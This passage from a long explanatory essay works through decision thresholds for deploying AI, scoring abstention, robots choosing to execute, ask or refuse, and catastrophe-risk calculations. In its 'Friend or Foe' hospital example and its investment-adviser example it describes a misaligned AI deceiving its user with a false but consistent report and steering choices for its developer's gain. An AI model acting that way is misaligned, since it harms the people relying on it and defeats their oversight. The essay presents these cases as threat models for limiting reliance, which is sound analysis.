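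Suppose the trial's estimate has a normal distribution, and measure effects in units of its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. A 5% test's largest average loss from rejecting a good product is about 0.84, which occurs when the true benefit is about 1.45 and the test rejects the product 58% of the time. Its largest average loss from approving a bad product is about 0.008, which occurs when the true harm is about 0.4 and the test approves the product about 2% of the time. The 5% test is the minimax-regret choice only if K makes these losses equal, which requires a K of about 102.

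| Level of the test | K if all errors of one kind cost the same | K if losses grow with the size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 19 | 102 |
| 1% | 99 | 970 |

Both columns assume that the regulator has no prior beliefs about the products and commits to a rule before seeing the data. The right-hand column also assumes a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error, and losses proportional to the effect. An AI system's harms might grow faster than whatever the trial measures, for example if many small failures combine into a large one. In that case, a different K would justify the same test.

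When K is 1, the regulator should approve whatever performs better in the trial, however small the difference. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) compares this rule with a 5% significance test for a trial with 145 patients per treatment. The largest regret was 1 successful treatment lost per 100 patients under this rule and 5 under the 5% test. The test did worst when the new treatment helped 8 more patients in 100 than the old one, because it still rejected the new treatment about 60% of the time.

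A regulator who judged rules by their worst result instead of their largest regret would approve nothing, because any rule that sometimes approves products could approve a harmful one, while rejecting everything guarantees the status quo. The worst-case rule in the earlier example could permit deployment only because the evidence ruled out probabilities below a.

A regulator may also be able to order a second trial. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) extends the regret calculation to this case and derives two cutoffs for the result of the first trial. The regulator orders the second trial when the result falls between them, as in Pauker and Kassirer's rule for testing.

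### Tests as a deterrent

A strict test can also be justified because it discourages companies from submitting products they know don't work. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov considers a company that knows whether its drug works, while the regulator does not. The company pays for the trial and profits only if the drug is approved. If the chance of approving a useless drug is below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, a company with such a drug loses money on average by testing it.

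Tetenov puts the average cost of a large final-stage trial at $119 million and the average profit from approval at $802 million, which gives a level of about 15%. For the best-selling tenth of drugs, which earn about 5.5 times as much, the level is 2.7%. The regulator can calculate both levels without a cost ratio.

Cheaper safety tests do less to deter developers from submitting unsafe AI systems. If a developer could earn $1 billion from releasing a system and the test cost $1 million, the test would have to pass fewer than 0.1% of unsafe systems to deter a developer who knew its system was unsafe from submitting it. Even then, the test would not deter a developer who wrongly believed its system was safe.

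### Degrees of ambiguity aversion

People can dislike ambiguity without considering only the worst case. Sevim and Felder represent this with the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. The decision-maker first calculates each action's expected utility under every probability that might be correct. They then apply a concave function to these expected utilities and average the results, weighting each by how likely they think that probability is to be correct. The concave function penalizes actions whose expected utility depends heavily on the unknown probability, just as a concave utility function penalizes risky outcomes when people know the probabilities.

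Suppose R is 19 and a developer thinks the chance of safety is either 92% or 99%. Deploying yields −0.6 on average in the first case and 0.8 in the second. If the developer considers the two cases equally likely, the overall average is 0.1, and a developer who is neutral about ambiguity should deploy.

Now suppose the developer applies the concave function −e^(−kx) to each expected result x, where a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. With k at 1, deploying is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.13, so the developer should withhold. To deploy, the developer must be more confident that 99% is the right figure:

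| Ambiguity aversion (k) | Required confidence that 99% is the right figure | Average chance of safety this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 85% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 95% | 98.7% |

As k increases without limit, the decision approaches that of the worst-case rule, which withholds the system as long as 92% remains possible.

People who are averse to ambiguity favor the action with the narrower spread of expected utilities, which can be deployment. The shop owner in the previous section could pay $20,000 for a reliable security system that prevents a $50,000 loss. Suppose the chance of an attack is equally likely to be 30% or 46%. Without the system, the owner would lose an average of $15,000 or $23,000, depending on which chance is correct. An owner who is neutral about ambiguity would go without it, because the overall average loss is $19,000, but a sufficiently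 averse owner would buy it.

When the ambiguity comes from the system, Sevim and Felder's results imply that ambiguity aversion raises both the probability of safety needed to test rather than withhold and the probability needed to deploy without testing. Some developers who would have deployed immediately now test first, and some who would have tested now withhold without testing. The range of beliefs at which testing is worthwhile may become wider or narrower, so ambiguity aversion can increase or reduce the demand for tests.

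Sevim and Felder also consider people who dislike not knowing what a test will reveal. This aversion always reduces demand for tests, and other researchers have used it to explain why few people take genetic tests.

### Relying on an AI that may be misaligned

The same ideas apply to the hospital in *Friend or Foe*. It knows that 40% of patients need a treatment, but not which ones. The hospital gains 1 for treating a patient who needs the treatment, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated.

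The hospital asks the AI how the need for treatment relates to a patient characteristic that divides the population into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The hospital treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population.

In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly the patients who need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in that group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

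The hospital can limit the damage by giving the AI a characteristic that picks out just under 20% of patients. The AI cannot then persuade the hospital to treat the remaining 80%, because fewer than half of them would need treatment even if that group included everyone who does. The hospital now gains or loses at most about 0.2.

| Policy | Result with an aligned AI | Result with a misaligned AI | Best policy if the chance of misalignment is |
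|---|---|---|---|
| Full reliance | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Limited reliance | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No reliance | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The cost ratio, R, sets the cutoffs. Moving from no reliance to limited reliance risks 0.2 to gain 0.2, so R is 1 and the hospital needs 50% confidence that the AI is aligned. Moving from limited to full reliance risks another 0.4 to gain another 0.2, so R is 2 and the hospital needs 67% confidence.

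If the hospital knows only that the chance of misalignment is between 20% and 40%, the two earlier rules again lead to different choices. At 40%, full reliance yields 0 on average and limited reliance yields 0.04, so limited reliance is better under the worst-case rule. Full reliance is better under minimax regret because its largest regret is 0.04, compared with 0.08 for limited reliance.

The model assumes that the AI is either completely aligned or completely hostile, and that the hospital decides only once. A real system that behaves badly in only a few ways would probably do less damage than the worst case, and the hospital might notice the system's mistakes as it treated more patients.

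### Should the decision-maker choose a single probability?

Bayesian decision theorists would tell the decision-maker to choose a single probability and apply the ordinary threshold to it. Someone who thinks every value from 92% to 99% is equally likely should use the average, 95.5%, which leads to the same choice as the midpoint rule. Someone who thinks the lower values are more likely, and whose average is 94%, should withhold.

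Bayesians can point out that the worst-case rule ignores most of what the decision-maker knows. When R is 19, it rejects a system whose chance of being safe is between 94% and 99.9%, but accepts one whose chance is between 95% and 95.5%. An AI agent built to follow such a rule can also ignore favorable evidence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of reward may change at every step. Even if one option keeps giving more reward, the agent does not start to favor it, because an adversary might be making it look attractive. This protects the agent from an adversary but loses reward when there is none.

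Minimax regret depends on both ends of the range, so it is sensitive to how people choose them. If somebody persuades the developer that 88% is also possible, the midpoint falls from 95.5% to 93.5% and the decision changes, even if everyone thinks 88% is very unlikely.

A decision-maker who commits to a minimax-regret rule before collecting data may also want to abandon it afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the evidence for a policy is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the rule still rejects the policy. In other cases, the rule adopts a policy whose estimated effect is negative.

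The main reply to the Bayesians is that the evidence may not justify any single number. Two evaluators with the same incomplete records could put the probability of safety at 93% and 97%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Sevim and Felder report the argument that people are right to be cautious about beliefs they have chosen somewhat arbitrarily. Manski prefers to state the whole range and accepts that the decision-maker can then call a choice "reasonable" but not optimal.

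Bayesians can answer that the ends of the range are judgments too, and that the developer still has to decide. A risk-neutral developer who deploys when R is 19 is acting as if the chance of safety were at least 95%, even if they won't state a probability.

But people's choices do not always fit a single probability. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls and another contains them in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. If they were using a single probability for the second urn, they would have to think red and black each had less than a 50% chance, which is impossible. Bayesians regard this preference as a mistake, while defenders of ambiguity aversion see it as a sensible response to missing information.

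Whether a decision should reflect a dislike of uncertainty may depend on who is deciding. Sevim and Felder cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey's view that regulators should not let their own anxiety about uncertainty influence decisions for the public. A doctor may reasonably take a patient's dislike of ambiguity into account, at least when doing so harms nobody else.

A good test can settle the decision even if this argument remains unresolved. Suppose the range is 92% to 99% and the system takes the earlier test, which passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Under either rule, the system would be deployed after a pass, which raises the range to between 99.0% and 99.9%, and withheld after a failure, which lowers it to between 56% and 92%. Even if the test passed half of all unsafe systems, a pass would raise the low end to 95.4%, just enough to deploy under either rule.

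## One system, many users with different risk tolerances

Millions of people may use the same AI system, and they can need different confidence thresholds for the same kind of answer. A wrong date hardly matters in a pub quiz, but a wrong dose could kill a nurse's patient. Each question put to a deployed system involves a small deployment decision, because the system can either answer or decline. Giving a wrong answer is like wrongly deploying a system, and declining a question it would have answered correctly is like wrongly withholding one.

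### Chow's rule for declining to answer

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) works out when a machine that recognizes patterns, such as printed characters, should pass a doubtful case to a person instead of answering. Suppose an error costs 1, passing a case on costs d, and a correct answer costs nothing. The machine should then give its most probable answer only if the chance of that answer being wrong is at most d.

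For example, suppose a misdirected letter costs a post office $1 and sorting a letter by hand costs 10 cents. The sorting machine should act on its reading of an address only if it is at least 90% confident that the reading is correct. Misreading an address costs 90 cents more than sending the letter to be sorted by hand, and hand-sorting a letter the machine would have read correctly wastes 10 cents, so the cost ratio R is 9 and the usual formula also gives a threshold of 90%.

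Chow also showed how the cutoff trades errors against rejections. Letters at the 90% cutoff have a 10% chance of being sent to the wrong place, so raising the cutoff slightly prevents about one error for every ten extra letters sorted by hand. A post office willing to sort 20 extra letters by hand to prevent one error should use a cutoff of 95%.

### A scoring rule that states the threshold

Language models often guess when they should decline to answer, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, it is worth guessing even with a 1% chance of being right. A model that does well has learned to act as if wrong answers did no harm, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0%.

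Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold, t, in each question and scoring the answer accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty equals the cost ratio R, because declining a question the model would have answered correctly forgoes 1 point.

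| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for an answer given with 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

A well-calibrated model could serve all three of these users if each stated a threshold. If nobody states one, the model has to use a single threshold that will be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

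### The tolerances built into current models

Current models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that asks factual questions in fields such as law and health. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

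In late 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, which is the 22% it got wrong divided by the 32% it didn't answer correctly. In September, on an earlier version of the test with some easier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

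These rates are not thresholds. A model may guess often because its training penalized errors only lightly, or because it is overconfident and assigns its wrong answers a high probability of being right. The effect on the user is much the same in both cases.

The best model therefore depends on the user's threshold. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Scoring both models by the rule above gives these results per 100 questions:

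| User's threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 is better for people whose threshold is below about 35%, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for everyone else. This assumes that neither model would change its behavior if the user stated the penalty.

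### Telling a model the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether models change their behavior when the prompt states the scoring rule. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models declined more often when the confidence threshold was higher, but they still answered too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model scored below zero on average, so a user would have done better with a program that always replied "I don't know".

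At the 50% threshold, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. Having the model also answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed raised the score to 0.30. Without a stated rule, the same check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, because it also blocked some correct answers. A developer who wants to do well on ordinary benchmarks therefore has a reason to leave the check out.

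Training a model to follow a stated threshold was difficult at first. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family on math problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Each problem came with a random threshold, and the rewards followed the 2025 scoring rule. The trained model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even when the threshold was 0%.

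*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the average reward for those answers from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This division can remove the effect of the penalty's size.

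Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving four wrong answers and declining four times, and that declining earns 0. With a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer earns −1, so the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer earns −9, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which in both cases gives −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for declining. The model therefore cannot learn from this group that errors matter more at 90%. Only groups with correct answers, wrong answers and refusals preserve the difference, and these were rare.

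When He and colleagues removed the division, the penalty grew without limit as the threshold approached 100%, so questions with high thresholds could dominate the training and make it unstable. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for a threshold t by (1 − t)^b, and raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a 90% threshold, a correct answer earns 1 at the start and 0.1 at the end, while a wrong one loses 9 at the start and 0.9 at the end. The penalty is always nine times the reward, so the best policy stays the same. The model again failed to distinguish the thresholds when the researchers restored the division or kept b at 1 throughout.

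They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. Half were math problems, and half were questions about short texts, some of which lacked the necessary information. On eight benchmarks, the smaller model declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained in the standard way, so learning to decline had reduced its accuracy only slightly.

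A user who asked for 90% therefore got answers that were right 81% of the time on average. The results were worst for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of such facts, the larger model knew 8% of the answers, and its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 37 percentage points on average. It would have scored higher by declining every question. There was no shortfall on grade-school math problems.

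A model whose answers are 90% accurate overall may still be answering questions it should decline. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 99% confidence and another 20 with 60% confidence. It will get about 111 of the 120 right, or 92.5%. But for a user with a 90% threshold, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −9, so each of the 20 weaker answers scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average.

### Stating confidence and letting the user decide

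A model can give its confidence in an answer and let each user decide whether to rely on it, instead of following a threshold. Jeffrey recommended the same division of labor for scientists. Wu and colleagues adopted this approach after their first method failed, and derived a reward for it by averaging over users with different thresholds.

Imagine that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that the model states confidence p. Users with thresholds up to p accept the answer, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The others treat the answer as "I don't know" and score their own threshold, t. (Giving credit of t for declining creates the same incentives as penalizing errors by t/(1 − t).) If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the average score is

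pq + (1 − p²)/2,

which is highest when p equals q. A model that states 90% when the true chance is 70% lowers the average from 0.745 to 0.725. The model therefore earns the most by being calibrated, and the trainer doesn't need to know what any particular user's threshold is.

Training with this kind of reward made the small Qwen3 model better than much stronger models at distinguishing its correct math answers from its incorrect ones. On 100 very hard problems, it solved only 40%, while GPT-5 solved 68%, but it gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. Some of this skill carried over to factual questions, which this training did not cover, although GPT-5 was better there, with 84% against 70%.

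He et al. compared their method, in which a model follows a given confidence threshold, with one that trains models to state their confidence. They averaged scores over thresholds from 0% to 90%, penalizing errors according to the threshold. Their method scored slightly better with the larger model and slightly worse with the smaller one. They trained each model only once, so these differences may be due to chance.

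The difference was clearer at high thresholds. The model trained to state its confidence gave only multiples of 10%, so users with thresholds of 91% and 99% would have accepted the same answers, although their cost ratios are about 10 and 99. The model trained to follow thresholds responded to changes of one percentage point, at least on competition math. But stated confidence has the advantage that several people with different thresholds can use the same answer.

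### When the system can also ask

An AI agent often has a third option, which is to ask the user what they meant. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, studied robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask a question or refuse. Derner assigned a cost to each combination:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
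|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers reflect the operator's preferences. For example, asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because a person who insists might persuade the robot to carry it out.

Suppose the robot assigns probability p to an instruction being clear and 1 − p to it being unsafe. Executing has an expected cost of 20(1 − p), and asking has an expected cost of p + 2(1 − p). Executing therefore has a lower expected cost than asking when p is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has an expected cost of 4p, which is lower than that of asking when p is below 2/5, or 40%. Between 40% and about 95%, the robot should ask.

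| If the instruction is not clear, it is | Execute if the chance that it is clear is above | Refuse if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 83% | Never refuse |
| Infeasible | 67% | 25% |
| Unsafe | 95% | 40% |

If the robot could only execute or refuse, R would be 20/4 = 5, and it should execute a possibly unsafe instruction whenever it was at least 83% confident that the instruction was safe. Being able to ask raises the confidence it needs to execute and lowers the confidence below which it should refuse, as Pauker and Kassirer found for doctors who can order a test.

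When more than two conditions are possible, the robot compares the expected costs of executing, asking and refusing. If an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear, a 5% chance of being ambiguous and a 5% chance of being unsafe, the expected cost is 1.25 for executing, 1.00 for asking and 3.75 for refusing, so the robot should ask.

People who dislike interruptions need different thresholds. One of Derner's alternative tables raises the cost of asking to 2 when an instruction is clear and to 3 when it is unsafe. With these costs, the robot should ask only when the chance that a possibly unsafe instruction is clear is between 60% and 89%. It then executes and refuses more often without checking, so a user who wants fewer questions has to accept that the robot will carry out more unsafe instructions and refuse more clear ones.

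Derner's system estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A statistical model fitted to household instructions then combines the results. Derner tested the system with three small language models, using written instructions and no physical robot.

The system's average cost was 0.28 per new household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. One of these told the language model the costs and let it choose, so telling the model the costs was not enough to match the calculation. Derner also tried the system on other kinds of robots and on an outside benchmark without refitting it. Its cost was significantly lower in about half of those comparisons and never significantly higher.

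The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the test. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. If the system executed 2% of unsafe instructions, at a cost of 20 each, the average cost of an unsafe instruction would rise by 0.4.

Voting among the ten classifications, without the ratings, worked badly for some models because the votes were often unanimous. If all ten votes are "clear" for nearly every instruction that seems clear, the robot has to give all of those instructions the same probability. If only 90% of them really are clear and the rest are unsafe, none reaches the 95% threshold and the robot never executes anything without asking. In two of the six setups Derner tested, a system using only the vote never executed a clear instruction. With the ratings, the robot could tell the safer instructions from the riskier ones.

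### Should an agent copy its user's attitude to risk?

Somebody still has to choose the costs in the robot's table. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, describe two approaches. A "proxy agent" represents its user and takes the risks the user would take. With an "off-the-shelf tool", the developer fixes or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk in order to get good results.

Among human agents, a personal assistant follows whatever rules the assistant and client agree on, while a lawyer also has to follow the standards of the profession. Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute such differences to how high the stakes are, how voluntary the relationship is, and how the agent's actions affect other people. An AI agent that books restaurants can reasonably adopt its user's risk tolerance, but the developer has more reason to set limits on one that manages a pension or drives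 on public roads.

The main argument for copying each user's attitude to risk is that people judge an agent partly by the risks it takes for them. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both bets gain 4.5 on average, but an agent that treated them as equivalent would soon lose most users' trust. People who would accept the first bet also differ in how much they would stake as the amounts grow toward those in the second, so a single attitude will not suit everyone.

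One argument for caution applies when the agent does not know what risks its user would accept. In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know that the person's attitude is different. Someone who misses a gamble they would have taken can be disappointed, but someone who loses a gamble they would have refused can complain that another person exposed them to it.

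Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a reckless agent can expose its developers to lawsuits and damage their reputation. Developers may therefore be more cautious than most users would choose to be, like Lehner and Yeo's clinic.

Many small losses from excessive caution can outweigh a few large ones from boldness. When everyone shares a single setting, the total loss depends on how many users that setting suits. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that it can complete a task without damage. Some users have a cost ratio of 4, which gives a threshold of 80%, while others have a cost ratio of 19, which gives a threshold of 95%. Losses are measured in units of the value of a completed task, which is assumed to be the same for everyone.

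| Agent's setting | Average loss for a user with an 80% threshold | Average loss for a user with a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses 80%, so it acts | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always uses 95%, so it declines | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses the user's own threshold | 0 | 0 |

If 900 of 1,000 users have the lower threshold, users lose a total of 450 per task under the cautious setting and 100 under the bold one. The cautious setting is better only if more than a third of users have the higher threshold. This calculation includes only the users' own losses. If other people bear some of the damage, an agent that copies its user's threshold will take too many risks.

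Using each user's threshold avoids both losses, but the agent has to learn what that threshold is. It could do so from the user's past choices, instructions, or answers to questions about preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's choices in hypothetical gambles do not predict what they actually do, and that different ways of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. An agent might therefore act on a risk attitude its user does not have.

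A developer can combine the two approaches by starting with a cautious setting and letting users relax it within limits. With the figures above, if every user with an 80% threshold changed the setting after the first task, the total loss of 450 would occur once instead of on every task. The limits would still matter for actions that are irreversible or could harm others.

### Delegating to a capable but misaligned agent

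An agent's goals may also differ from its user's. People often delegate to such agents, as Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. For example, investors pay financial advisers higher fees than they would like because the advice is worth more than the fees. The question is when an AI system's greater ability makes up for its misalignment in the same way.

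Suppose someone who chooses their own investments earns $500 a year. An AI adviser is better at choosing funds but may favor ones that pay its developer a commission. With the adviser, they will earn $900 if it is aligned with them and $700 if it is misaligned. They should use the adviser even if they are certain it is misaligned, since they will still earn more than $500.

Now suppose the adviser could also choose the user's insurance. An aligned adviser would save the user $400 compared with what they would choose alone, but a misaligned one would sell them a bad policy and cost them $600. R is then 600/400 = 1.5, so the user should hand over this decision only if they are at least 60% confident that the adviser is aligned. A user who is 50% confident should let it choose the funds but not the insurance.

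Handing every possible decision to an agent is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a person should do so only if they would agree with the agent's preferences between any two actions after learning its beliefs and goals. It isn't enough for the agent to be right more often than the person. If they would still disagree about even one pair of actions, some decision will depend on that pair, and the person would do better to make that decision themselves.

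This can happen even when the goals are the same, as one of their examples shows. A person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent always estimates the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, but it is badly underconfident, because it always rains after an estimate of 60% and never after one of 40%.

If the ticket costs 50 cents, the person gains nothing on average by choosing alone, while the agent buys only when it is going to rain and gains 25 cents on average. At other prices, the agent does at least as well as the person, so the person should delegate this bet at any price. But the person would still disagree with some of the agent's choices. For example, if the ticket costs 90 cents and the agent gives a 60% chance of rain, the agent will not buy, although a person who knew it was underconfident would.

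The calculation also has to include the agent's reach, meaning the actions available to it. An adviser that can negotiate contracts or trade overnight will face decisions that its user would never have faced alone. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare how well the user would handle the problems the user would face with how well the agent would handle those it would face. A somewhat misaligned agent with a wide reach can do better than a perfectly aligned one that can do little.

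Their proofs assume that both the person and the agent maximize expected utility, which they accept is rarely true, especially of AI systems based on neural networks. The person also has to estimate how a misaligned agent would use its extra powers. In the investment example, the adviser was worth using at any level of confidence because even a misaligned one left the user with $700. That might not hold if the adviser could also borrow money in the user's name.

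## How much catastrophic risk different risk preferences accept

The threshold formula also applies when a wrong deployment would kill everyone, provided the decision-maker can put extinction and the benefits of AI on the same scale. Nick Bostrom, Charles Jones, and Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have each tried to calculate the largest extinction risk worth accepting. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%. None of them claims to know how dangerous AI is, so their answers differ almost entirely because of what they count as a benefit and how they value it.

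### Forty years of life against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, where the launch either succeeds or immediately kills everyone. Without the launch, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, better medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

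If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97.1%. This is the usual formula with years of life as the unit. An unsafe launch loses H = 40 years per person and a safe one gains B = 1,400 − 40 = 1,360, so the cost ratio R is 40/1,360, or about 0.03. The confidence threshold is 40/1,400, or 2.9%. Most earlier examples made a wrong deployment the costlier error, but here a wrong withholding is 34 times as costly.

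Bostrom's general formula also includes quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

| Life expectancy after success | Highest acceptable risk if life is as good as now | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
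| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, B is 20, R is 2 and the threshold is 67%. Most of the 97% therefore comes from the assumption that AI will largely abolish aging.

Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a concave utility function over years of life, using a relative risk aversion of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. By itself, this lowers the acceptable risk of catastrophe only from 97% to 93%.

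Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, has a much larger effect. At 3% a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 as about 33. H is then about 18 and B about 14, so the acceptable risk falls to 44%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 72%, and adding the concave utility function lowers it to 61%.

### How long Bostrom's model would wait

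A developer can also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk falls by a fixed share each year. In Bostrom's basic model, without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should take place at a risk of 18.6%. During another year of waiting, about 2.5% of people would die, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life. That loss just offsets what another year of research would add to the survivors' chances. The reasoning resembles Binder's waiting rule, with ordinary deaths in place of threats to humanity.

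The best risk at launch does not depend on the date, so someone who repeats the calculation a year later will choose the same launch date. The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50%. Each column after the second adds one assumption to the column before it:

| Yearly fall in the risk | All years count equally | 3% discounting | Life after success twice as good | Concave utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
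| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The best delay is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research makes little difference, and a short wait is enough if it works quickly. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year or less, launching immediately is best in all four versions.

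Discounting usually favors delay because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries of life that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person also dislikes waiting for it, so a higher discount rate can favor an earlier launch.

People with fewer years left to live should want an earlier launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting, someone with 10 years left should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are ill or poor have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

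Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study it directly. In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year at first and 2% a year later. The best plan is then often to reach that capability quickly and pause for months or a few years before launching.

### Running the AI for longer

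*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) measures the benefit of AI mainly in consumption, the goods and services people use. In its model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. After T years, consumption is e^(0.1T) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T).

The AI should run until

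v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, since estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Another year of the AI then risks 1% of something worth six years' consumption, a cost of 6%, for a gain of 10%. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and v rises. When it reaches 10, the AI should stop.

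How long that takes depends on society's relative risk aversion:

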